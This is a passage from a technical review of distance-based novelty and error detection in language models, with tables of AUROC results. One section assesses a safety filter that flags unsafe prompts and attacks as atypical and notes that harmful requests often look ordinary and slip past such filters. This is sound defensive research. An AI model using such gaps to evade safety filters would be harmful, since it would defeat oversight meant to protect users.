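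| Reference set | OOD texts | Nearest neighbor, pretrained | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Nearest neighbor, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| HuffPost, some classes | HuffPost, other classes | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.877 |

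Fine-tuning made other datasets harder to detect and unseen classes easier.

### Why fine-tuning reverses the pattern

The angles between embeddings explain the reversal. In the pretrained model, the average embeddings of two newsgroup topics are only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from its own topic's average. All 20 topics therefore form a single cluster. Texts from other datasets form separate clusters, so they are easy to detect. HuffPost articles from unseen classes are in the same cluster as those from familiar classes.

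Fine-tuning breaks up the single cluster. After one pass through the newsgroup data, the topic averages are about 91 degrees apart, and a typical post is 20 degrees from its own topic's average. The model maps every input toward one of the topics it was trained on. A sentence from RTE fits none of them, so it lands between the most similar topics, closer to familiar posts than before. The same spreading helps detect unseen HuffPost classes because it separates articles that used to overlap. By one measure, the gap between familiar and unseen classes grew from 0.1 to 12 degrees.

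Further fine-tuning makes detection worse. One version of the fine-tuned model classified 81% of newsgroup posts correctly after one pass through the training data and 86% after ten, but its AUROC for detecting text from the RTE dataset with Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.955 to 0.919. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early if the same model has to classify posts and detect text from other sources. They relate the decline to a 2021 finding by Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning distorts general features learned in pretraining and so lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data.

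Another option is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a classifier on its embeddings. This leaves the distances unchanged, but accuracy on the 20 topics reached only 61%. Guessing would give about 5%, so the frozen embeddings still contain a lot of information about topic. An engineer who can run both networks can use the fine-tuned one for the task and the pretrained one for detection.

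The kind of fine-tuning matters too. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to write the class name as its next words, instead of attaching a separate classifier. Detection of text from other datasets stayed more accurate with this method. On banking requests from unseen classes, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.896 to 0.958.

### Larger language models

Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters without fine-tuning, using the last token's hidden state as the embedding. They scored each text by Mahalanobis distance and by cosine distance to the most similar reference text. When the reference set was film reviews or newsgroup posts and the OOD text came from other datasets, both scores had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model.

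The near-OOD texts were short requests about banking or travel. Half the classes in each domain served as the reference set and the other half as OOD text.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
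| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

The largest model is clearly the best, but the 30-billion model is no better than the 13-billion one on Mahalanobis distance, so four models are too few to establish a trend. Even the 65-billion model missed between 8% and 26% of the unfamiliar requests at the 95% threshold. Numerical precision also affects the result. Storing the 7-billion model's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its AUROC for film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955.

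Liu and colleagues attribute the success of plain cosine distance to isotropy, the even spread of embeddings over all directions. Pairs of requests from their dataset have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 under LLaMA-7B and 0.999 under RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings all lie in a narrow cone.

The paper's own figures suggest that isotropy is only part of the explanation. An average cosine of 0.47 is far from the 0 that an even spread would give. Although its embeddings lie in a narrow cone, RoBERTa-large separated newsgroup posts from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.998 using cosine distance. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B beat RoBERTa-large on banking requests by 0.958 to 0.821 with Mahalanobis distance, which already removes a shared offset. LLaMA-7B is much larger and learned from far more text, so it may represent finer distinctions. RoBERTa-large, for example, tended to confuse questions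 about the size of a bill with questions about an account balance.

### Summarization and translation

Ren and colleagues tested models that write text rather than classify it. The table gives AUROCs for their BBC summarization model, with scores computed from the article (input) or the summary (output). The learned classifier is a logistic regression they trained to separate embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web documents.

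| OOD texts | Input, Mahalanobis | Input, relative Mahalanobis | Input, learned classifier | Output, relative Mahalanobis | Perplexity of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.424 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.665 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.851 |

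Any of the distances easily separates dialogues from BBC articles, but news from other publishers is harder to distinguish. Perplexity was slightly lower for the CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the BBC ones, making them seem more familiar. Among the three input scores, the learned classifier had the highest AUROC in every row except the dialogues, but its scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with its scores for dialogues. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed the news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which makes it more useful for measuring how novel a text is.

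The results for news are less certain than they appear in the table. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated this set-up with some changes, plain Mahalanobis distance on the output had an AUROC of 0.627 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues had found. The two teams' AUROCs for input distance were much closer, at 0.690 and 0.651. Nearest-neighbor distance on the input did worst in the repeat, with an FPR95 of 99%.

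Ren and colleagues treated legal text as OOD for their English-French translation model, but none of nine scores detected it, with AUROCs ranging from 0.355 to 0.511. Relative Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AUROC, so it tended to rate legal sentences as more typical of the training data than held-out sentences from that data. The legal text also shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did. It may well have been similar to the training data, and counted as OOD only because it came from a separate collection.

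All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer research still draws on them. Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used the same summarization model, from 2020, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the LLaMA experiments in its coverage of OOD detection in language models. The definition of OOD has also become harder to apply because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out, training on web-scale corpora has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. The near-perfect results are best read as a record of what older models could do with a single task as the reference set.

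### Meaning or format

Two datasets usually differ in much more than subject. Newsgroup posts are long and informal, image captions are single descriptive sentences, and requests to a voice assistant are a few words long. A detector could separate all three by length and style, without representing their subjects.

Two results from Uppaal and colleagues come close to separating these explanations. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, but IMDB's are often several paragraphs long, while SST-2's are a sentence or less. Mahalanobis distance separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.996. The two halves of the HuffPost collection have the same format and publisher but cover different subjects, and distance separated them with an AUROC of 0.550, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In these comparisons, distance under this encoder detected a change of format far better than a change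 of subject.

This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that averaging over all tokens and layers helps far more with differences in length than with new topics. But neither result rules out that distance can detect new meaning. LLaMA-65B separated familiar from unfamiliar banking requests with an AUROC of about 0.95, even though both had the same format. Part of that signal may be vocabulary, since requests to transfer money tend to contain the word "transfer".

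For a novelty score, near-OOD tests within one dataset are much more informative than tests across datasets. When only two different datasets are available, a quick check is to compute the AUROC of word count alone. If length separates them almost as well as distance does, the test gives little evidence that distance captures differences in meaning. A better check is to cut both sets to the same length, remove headers and other formatting, and recompute the AUROC for distance.

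### Does distance answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that a detector is supposed to determine whether an input came from a different distribution, but distance only shows whether the input's features are unlike those seen in training. They argue that distance can therefore give the wrong answer, because the network may not represent the difference between the distributions, or may represent it along with many differences that don't matter.

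To measure how much information is missing, they computed embeddings of ImageNet images and OOD images with four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each classifier and OOD dataset, they trained a linear model, which they call an oracle, to separate the two groups and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no access to the OOD data in advance, so the oracle's score estimates the best any distance could do. On the harder datasets, the oracle still made many errors. Its score isn't a strict upper limit, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear score could in principle do better.

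Li and colleagues also tested how much irrelevant directions in the embeddings hurt detection. They reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and kept whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC on the OOD data. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made others harder to detect, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD text to expect.

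They also use a one-dimensional example to show that a better model of the reference data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the true mean, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855, because a familiar input at −2 looks as unusual as an OOD input at 2. If the engineer instead measures distance from a point very far to the left, the AUROC rises to 0.921. That point is a terrible estimate of the mean, but distance from it increases in the direction where the OOD inputs lie. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio

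$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and the reference set provides only the denominator.

The objection about missing features is weaker for text encoders that were not trained on the task, because a general language model needs many distinctions to predict text. Uppaal and colleagues' results support this, since the pretrained model detected other datasets better than the fine-tuned one did. But broad training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large image model trained on web-scale data without labels, and the oracle's error on a hard near-OOD dataset was still above 5%. Their main test on text used a classifier's uncertainty instead of embedding distance, so it doesn't establish how much missing features limit embedding distance for text.

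The objection about irrelevant directions applies fully here. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, Mahalanobis distance separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of only 0.651, while the learned classifier reached 0.997 on the same input embeddings. The embeddings contained the information needed to separate the sources, but the distance gave it too little weight. Relative Mahalanobis distance partly corrects this by using a background corpus as a guess at what out-of-distribution text looks like. A learned classifier relies on such a guess even more. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar images, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class, it recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.

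The best reply is that a novelty score has a different purpose from OOD detection. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs whatever their source. Someone who wants to know whether a text is unlike a given collection doesn't need to infer where it came from, so distance from the collection is the right kind of measure. This reply is sound if the encoder's distances reflect the differences that person cares about, but the HuffPost result shows how badly they can fail to do so.

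### Flagging unsafe prompts as atypical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues apply the same idea to safety in *Trust the Typical*, published in February 2026. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, but theirs models only harmless prompts and flags whatever departs from them. They argue that attacks on language models must deviate from ordinary language to work, so such a filter should also catch previously unseen attacks.

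Their method, T3, uses about 40,000 harmless prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. It works as follows:

1. Three encoders embed every prompt. One of them is the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder from 2025.
2. Around each harmless prompt, the program draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest harmless neighbor. It records whether any of these balls contain the new prompt, and how many do.
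3. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any harmless reference prompts, and how many.
4. The three encoders yield 12 numbers in total. A density model fitted to the same numbers for harmless prompts turns them into a score.

On six benchmarks of toxic text, the stronger version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, its FPR95 was 2.0%, compared with 52% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter. Perspective did slightly better on another benchmark, Civil Comments. Ganguly and colleagues describe their FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, but their figures are more likely the share of harmful texts missed when the filter accepts 95% of the safe ones. In a test with 46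 attacks and 250 safe prompts, they report an FPR95 of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts.

As in other tests across datasets, a detector could do well on the toxicity benchmarks by recognizing where a text comes from. The harmless texts are mainly instructions for a chatbot, while most of the toxic ones are social media posts and comments. Testing with harmless posts from the same sites would show how much of the score comes from toxicity.

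T3 did less well when the harmful texts were also requests to a chatbot. The version that did better on toxic text had an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, but only 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. No method in the comparison, including T3, did noticeably better than chance on pairs of better and worse chatbot responses. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the "safe" responses also contained profanity and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. The strongest evidence for T3 comes from OR-Bench, where the AUROC was 0.934 even though the safe and toxic prompts belong to the same benchmark.

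Much of the performance comes from the third step, which uses the other prompts under test. The FPR95 on four test sets was between 21% and 35% with only the second step's measurements, and at most 1.6% with all the measurements. The toxicity benchmarks supplied up to 10,000 harmful texts each, and similar texts in one batch lie close together, so the ball around each is small and contains few harmless prompts. In a real service, a harmful prompt may arrive alone among thousands of harmless ones, which would make its ball larger and probably shrink the advantage.

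The same experiments are among the few to test plain distances with a recent encoder, Qwen3. On the toxicity benchmarks, nearest-neighbor distance had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance between 0.62 and 0.73. Larger encoders helped only moderately. A Gaussian score similar to Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.66 with the 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and 0.74 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

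On six sets of harmful requests and attacks, most AUROCs fell below 0.5, with a low of 0.22 for both distances. Harmful requests were therefore often closer to the harmless prompts than other harmless prompts were. A dangerous prompt does not have to be unusual, since a request for instructions to build a weapon can be a short, ordinary sentence, and many harmless prompts are long or eccentric.

### Alarms when novel text is rare

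Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if novel text is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and the detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 9,900 are familiar. The detector flags 95 of the novel inputs and 495 of the familiar ones, so it is right in 95 of 590 alarms, or about 16%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of familiar inputs,

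$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common novel text is, so they don't measure what share of a detector's alarms are correct. If 95% of a detector's alarms were correct when half of the inputs were novel, only 68% would be correct when a tenth were.

This effect appeared when Uppaal and colleagues used IMDB as the reference set and the short SST-2 reviews made up only a few percent of the test texts. Nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of 0.967, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that were correct across all thresholds, was 0.582.

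The usual threshold makes this worse because accepting 95% of familiar texts fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. If 1% of inputs are novel, only 17% of alarms are correct, even for a detector with an FPR95 of 0. A stricter threshold solves the problem if the detector's scores separate familiar and novel texts widely. If the detector catches 95% of novel texts, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for 90% to be correct. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of familiar text, since only 10 of 10,000 held-out familiar texts would lie above it.

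Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged texts. If the system refuses to answer them, it rejects about five familiar requests for every novel one. If a person reviews them, that person reads 590 texts instead of 10,000 and still sees 95 of the 100 novel ones.

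## Whether hidden-state distance predicts errors in generated text

A filter that wrongly rejects a familiar request does less harm if the model would have answered it badly anyway. Ren and colleagues tested this directly with selective generation, in which a system shows the model's output only when a score indicates that it is good. This requires the score to rank outputs by quality, whatever their source.

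### Ranking summaries by quality

The researchers ran their BBC summarization model on 100 documents from each of four sources: BBC news, CNN and Daily Mail news, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. Three paid workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the median was its quality. To compare a score with the ratings, they used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of summaries and counts the pairs that the score puts in the right order, $C$, and those that it puts in the wrong order, $D$. Ignoring ties,

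$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A tau of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the right order, and guessing gives a tau of 0. The signs in the table are set so that a positive tau means a larger distance, or a higher perplexity, goes with a worse summary.

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
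| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Output distance has the highest correlation of any single score when all four sources are pooled, but within BBC news both distances are almost useless.

Pooling produces this contrast because the model summarizes some sources much better than others. The average rating was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues, and distance from the BBC data puts the sources in roughly the same order. A score based only on the source, from 1 for BBC to 4 for dialogues, would not distinguish summaries from the same source, yet it would have a high pooled correlation. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, and in 60,000 of them the two summaries come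 from different sources. Even if output distance did not predict ratings within any source, it could reach a pooled correlation of 0.385 by ordering about 76% of those 60,000 pairs correctly.

The distances therefore help identify the worse dataset, but not the worse summary. With only 100 BBC summaries, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.13 in either direction, so a weak relationship can't be ruled out. Perplexity, however, reached 0.256 on the same summaries.

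Perplexity has the opposite weakness, becoming less correlated with quality as the distance from the training data grows. Its correlation fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Because the two scores are complementary, Ren and colleagues converted each summary's scores to percentiles and added them. This raised the pooled correlation with quality from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.415. A linear regression on perplexity and both distances, which needs some examples of known quality, reached 0.422. On BBC articles, neither combination beat perplexity alone, and using input distance instead of output distance in the sum lowered the correlation to 0.186.

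Withholding summaries by combined score shows the same pattern. The system withholds those of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and keeps almost all of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it has withheld about 30% of the total. Half of the test documents came from the two informal sources. A service that receives only news from one publisher has no such group to discard, so it would gain little from using distance.

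### Translation

For the translation model, the researchers measured quality with BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation from about 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human one.

| Score | Training domain only | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the output | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity of the translation | 0.309 | 0.286 |
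| COMET, a separate model trained on human ratings | 0.184 | 0.336 |
| Perplexity and input distance combined | 0.321 | 0.361 |

In translation, distance weakly predicts quality even within the training domain, and combining scores adds much less. The combined score still beats COMET, which needs a second large network. Distance is better than perplexity for choosing which translations to withhold only when the system withholds more than about 65% of them.

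Pooling adds less because the unfamiliar datasets aren't reliably harder. The model translated news from 2014 better than held-out text from its own training data, with a BLEURT of 0.731 against 0.674, although input distance separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.8. Relative Mahalanobis distance failed to detect that legal text came from a different source, rating it as more typical than the held-out text. But that rating matched the translation quality, as legal text was the best translated of the ten datasets, with a BLEURT of 0.781.

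### Distance from the model's own good answers

Ren and colleagues used small models, each trained for one task. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), on eleven datasets of questions and summaries.

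Their main measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). A program rejects answers one at a time, starting with the one that the score rates worst, and records the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under this curve, $A$, is then placed on a scale between random rejection and an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

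Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and the score rejects them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of remaining answers that are right is 0.5 at the start, then 0.67, 0.5 and 1 after the first three rejections, which averages 0.67. The oracle's average is 0.79 and random rejection's is 0.5, so the PRR is 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57. A negative PRR means the score does worse than random rejection.

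The usual distances (plain, relative and robust Mahalanobis), computed from one average embedding per answer, mostly had a PRR near or below zero. They were useful only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and even there the probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. Taking the embedding from a middle layer didn't help.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then changed the procedure in several ways:

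1. They compute a Mahalanobis distance for every token of the answer and average the distances, instead of averaging the hidden states first.
2. They fit the Gaussian only to tokens from answers that were good. For questions with a definite answer, this means exactly right. For the other tasks, it means that AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, gave more than 0.3.
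3. They repeat this at every layer, which gives one average distance per layer, and reduce these numbers to ten principal components.
4. They train a linear regression to predict the quality of an answer from the ten components, and in one version also from the answer's probability.

The order of averaging in the first step matters. Let an answer have the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with mean $\bar h$. If the same Gaussian is used for both, then

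$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D^2(h_i) = D^2(\bar h) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i-\bar h)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_i-\bar h).$$

The last term measures how widely the tokens are spread, and averaging the hidden states first removes it from the score. For example, two tokens that deviate by 5 standard deviations in opposite directions have an average hidden state with no deviation, but their average squared distance is 25.

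The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1. The distances are the relative version, combined by regression.

| Task | Answer probability | Token distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
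| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |

Distances alone predicted errors clearly better than probability on mathematics and medical questions, but clearly worse on trivia. The version using both distances and probability had the best average rank of the fourteen methods in the main comparison. This version and a variant that merges the scores by rank added 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample and compare several answers added at least 315%.

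But these scores are little evidence of novelty, because the reference set consists of the model's own successes on the same task. A small distance therefore means that an answer resembles previous good answers. The result depended on keeping only good answers in that set, which raised the PRR of the unsupervised token distances by 0.2 to 0.3 on the medical questions and TruthfulQA compared with fitting the Gaussian to all answers. The regression weakens the link with novelty further, because it can give a layer's distance either sign. If answers far from the reference set at some layer tend to be better, the regression will count a larger distance at that layer in an answer's favor.

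A score trained on one task may not transfer to another. When the researchers trained the combined regression on the other datasets and tested it on the one left out, its PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, below that of answer probability. On MMLU, it fell only from 0.816 to 0.681. The variant that merges the scores by rank declined less and had the best average rank in this test.

The token distances also helped less with individual claims inside a long answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A method based on the probabilities of alternative words reached 0.716, and combining the two gave 0.750.

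### When wrong answers are the typical ones

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much less favorable result. It compares 46 scores in twelve settings, covering four tasks with each of three models. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in ten settings, and the robust version was among the five worst in seven.

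Each task has its own definition of failure:

- In RAGTruth, the model answers from documents that it has been given, and human annotators mark anything that the documents don't support.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long answers, which count as failures if they contain too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the model fails if it doesn't reject the premise.

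The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

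Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the distances fail because a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so it needn't be unusual. If a model gives the year 1847 instead of 1874, the subject, style and length of the sentence stay the same, and encoders also represent numbers poorly. They add that the results may depend on the choice of layer, training data and background corpus.

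This explains an AUROC of 0.5, but not one of 0.27, which means the failures tended to be closer to the reference set than the good answers were. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.73, higher than any of the 46 scores on RAGTruth.

The choice of reference set could produce this reversal. The Gaussians were fitted to 1,000 training examples per task, with no filter for correctness mentioned. The models failed on 57% to 96% of the test questions across the twelve settings. If the reference answers were wrong as often, each Gaussian was centered on a typical failure. On NonExistentRefusal, for example, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters accepted the false premise 96% of the time, so a correct refusal was unusual.

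Answer length may also contribute to the reversal. The embedding is an average over the answer's tokens, so if tokens varied independently around a common center, doubling an answer's length would halve its expected squared distance from that center. Long answers would then have small distances, and on RAGTruth they are also the most likely to contain an error. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The reversal is strongest on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, the two tasks on which longer answers were most often wrong. But length can't explain the 0.40 on LongWiki, where the number of tokens predicted errors no better than guessing.

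The small number of reference answers probably causes a statistical problem as well. The hidden states have 4,096 coordinates in the two smaller models and 5,120 in the larger one, so 1,000 reference answers don't vary at all in at least three quarters of the directions. A new answer almost always deviates a little in those directions, which may make its distance larger than that of every reference answer.

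Another result fits this suspicion. Agnimo and colleagues also tested a hybrid score that averages an answer's percentiles for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both relative to the training answers. Its average AUROC matched perplexity's to two decimals on all four tasks. Adding a distance score with an AUROC of 0.27 should have changed the ranking, unless nearly every test answer was beyond the 99th percentile of distance, because the distance would then add the same amount to each.

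The results are also limited to three models from 2023, Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers had to use these because RAGTruth's human annotations exist only for answers from a fixed set of models. On PreciseWikiQA, the models got between 7% and 14% of the answers right. A model that is right most of the time would give a very different reference set, which could reverse the relationship between distance and errors.

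### Distance between solutions to the same problem

A narrower reference set gives much better results. In *LPDS* (May 2026), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues measured how far a model's solution lies from correct solutions to variants of the same problem. They started from a template such as "{name} can peel {number} {food} a minute", followed by a question. Filling in the blanks changes the names and numbers but not the reasoning. For each template, they fitted a Gaussian to the average hidden states of 200 correct solutions, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance of a new solution from that Gaussian.

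The test covered 100 templates from each of three collections, with 1,000 variants per template. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Trends were similar in models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Score | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance to the closest correct solution | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
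| Distance to the 10th nearest correct solution | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of the solution | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one solution into another. It uses no hidden states, yet it comes within 2 to 4 points of Mahalanobis distance at predicting errors. Most of the signal is therefore visible in the text, because the model stops following the usual steps when it goes wrong. Mondorf and colleagues also read solutions at different distances. Those at medium distances typically had small arithmetic errors, while at the largest distances the reasoning had often broken down.

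These figures pool all the templates in a collection, so template difficulty could inflate them, as the source did for summaries. But the same experiments show that distance also predicts errors within a template. The researchers searched for variants by changing one blank at a time and keeping those whose solutions lay farthest out. After six rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model's median accuracy on the kept variants was 0%. The researchers also sorted the variants found for each template into 20 groups by distance. In the farthest group, the 8-billion-parameter model got 11% right and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 42%. Both stayed above 80% in the nearer groups.

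The small reference set may have caused problems for Agnimo and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to here, although 200 solutions leave even more directions with no variation. Correct solutions to one template are nearly identical in form, so a deviation in a direction where none of the 200 varies is a sign of an error.

This makes the method useful for finding weaknesses in a model before release. It is less useful as a filter on live requests, because few of them come with 200 correct solutions to the same problem. It also does not distinguish a mistake from an original idea, since a correct solution by an unusual route would also lie far from the reference set.

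### Without any reference texts

The same analogy between errors and unfamiliar inputs has led to scores that need no reference set. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) compare a language model that makes up an answer to an image classifier that has never seen a zebra and, when shown one, must still choose a class it knows. A language model is in effect a classifier that chooses among the tokens of its vocabulary at each step, so out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for classifiers should also work on it. But many of these detectors need statistics of the training data, which is either secret or too large to process.

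Their solution is to use the model's output layer instead. This layer has a weight vector $w_v$ for each token $v$, and without bias terms the token with the largest $w_v^\top z$ is the most likely one for a hidden state $z$. The distance that $z$ would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the top token $a$ is at least

$$\frac{(w_a - w_c)^\top z}{\lVert w_a - w_c \rVert}.$$

If two tokens have weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the hidden state $z$ is (2, 1), the tokens score 6 and 4, and $z$ is 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary between them. The method divides such distances by the distance from $z$ to an estimated center of the training data, then averages the results over the most likely alternative tokens and all steps of the answer. A small average suggests an error.

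For the center, Liu and colleagues use the point at which the output layer favors no token over any other, instead of an average computed from the task's training data. In the model they studied most closely, this point is the origin. They compared the two centers using a related score, which measures how well the hidden state lines up with the top token's weight vector. On a test of commonsense questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.661 with their center and 0.628 with the training-data average. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.632.

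The boundary score, with the number of alternatives tuned for each dataset, did better:

| Model and task | Perplexity | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, commonsense | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, algebra | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, commonsense | 0.619 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics | 0.715 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, algebra | 0.717 | 0.782 |

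It added about 2% to the time per token. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, whose answers are only a few tokens long and so give few steps to average.

Although the method comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it measures a form of confidence, namely how strongly the model favors its chosen token. A large distance therefore suggests that an error is less likely, the opposite of what it suggests in a novelty score. A model's confidence can be high for a false statement that appeared many times in its training data, and low on a familiar subject when several wordings are equally good.

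### The reference set and the definition of failure

The studies seem to contradict one another, but they measured distance from different things.

| Test | Reference set | Failure | Did a large distance indicate failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, four sources | BBC articles and their summaries | low human rating | yes |
| Ren and colleagues, BBC only | the same | low human rating | hardly at all |
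| Vazhentsev and colleagues, token distances | the model's good answers on the task | wrong or unsupported answer | mostly, after training a regression |
| Agnimo and colleagues | training examples for the task, with no stated filter | wrong or unsupported answer, or no refusal | no, and often the reverse |
| Mondorf and colleagues | correct solutions to the same problem | wrong final number | yes |

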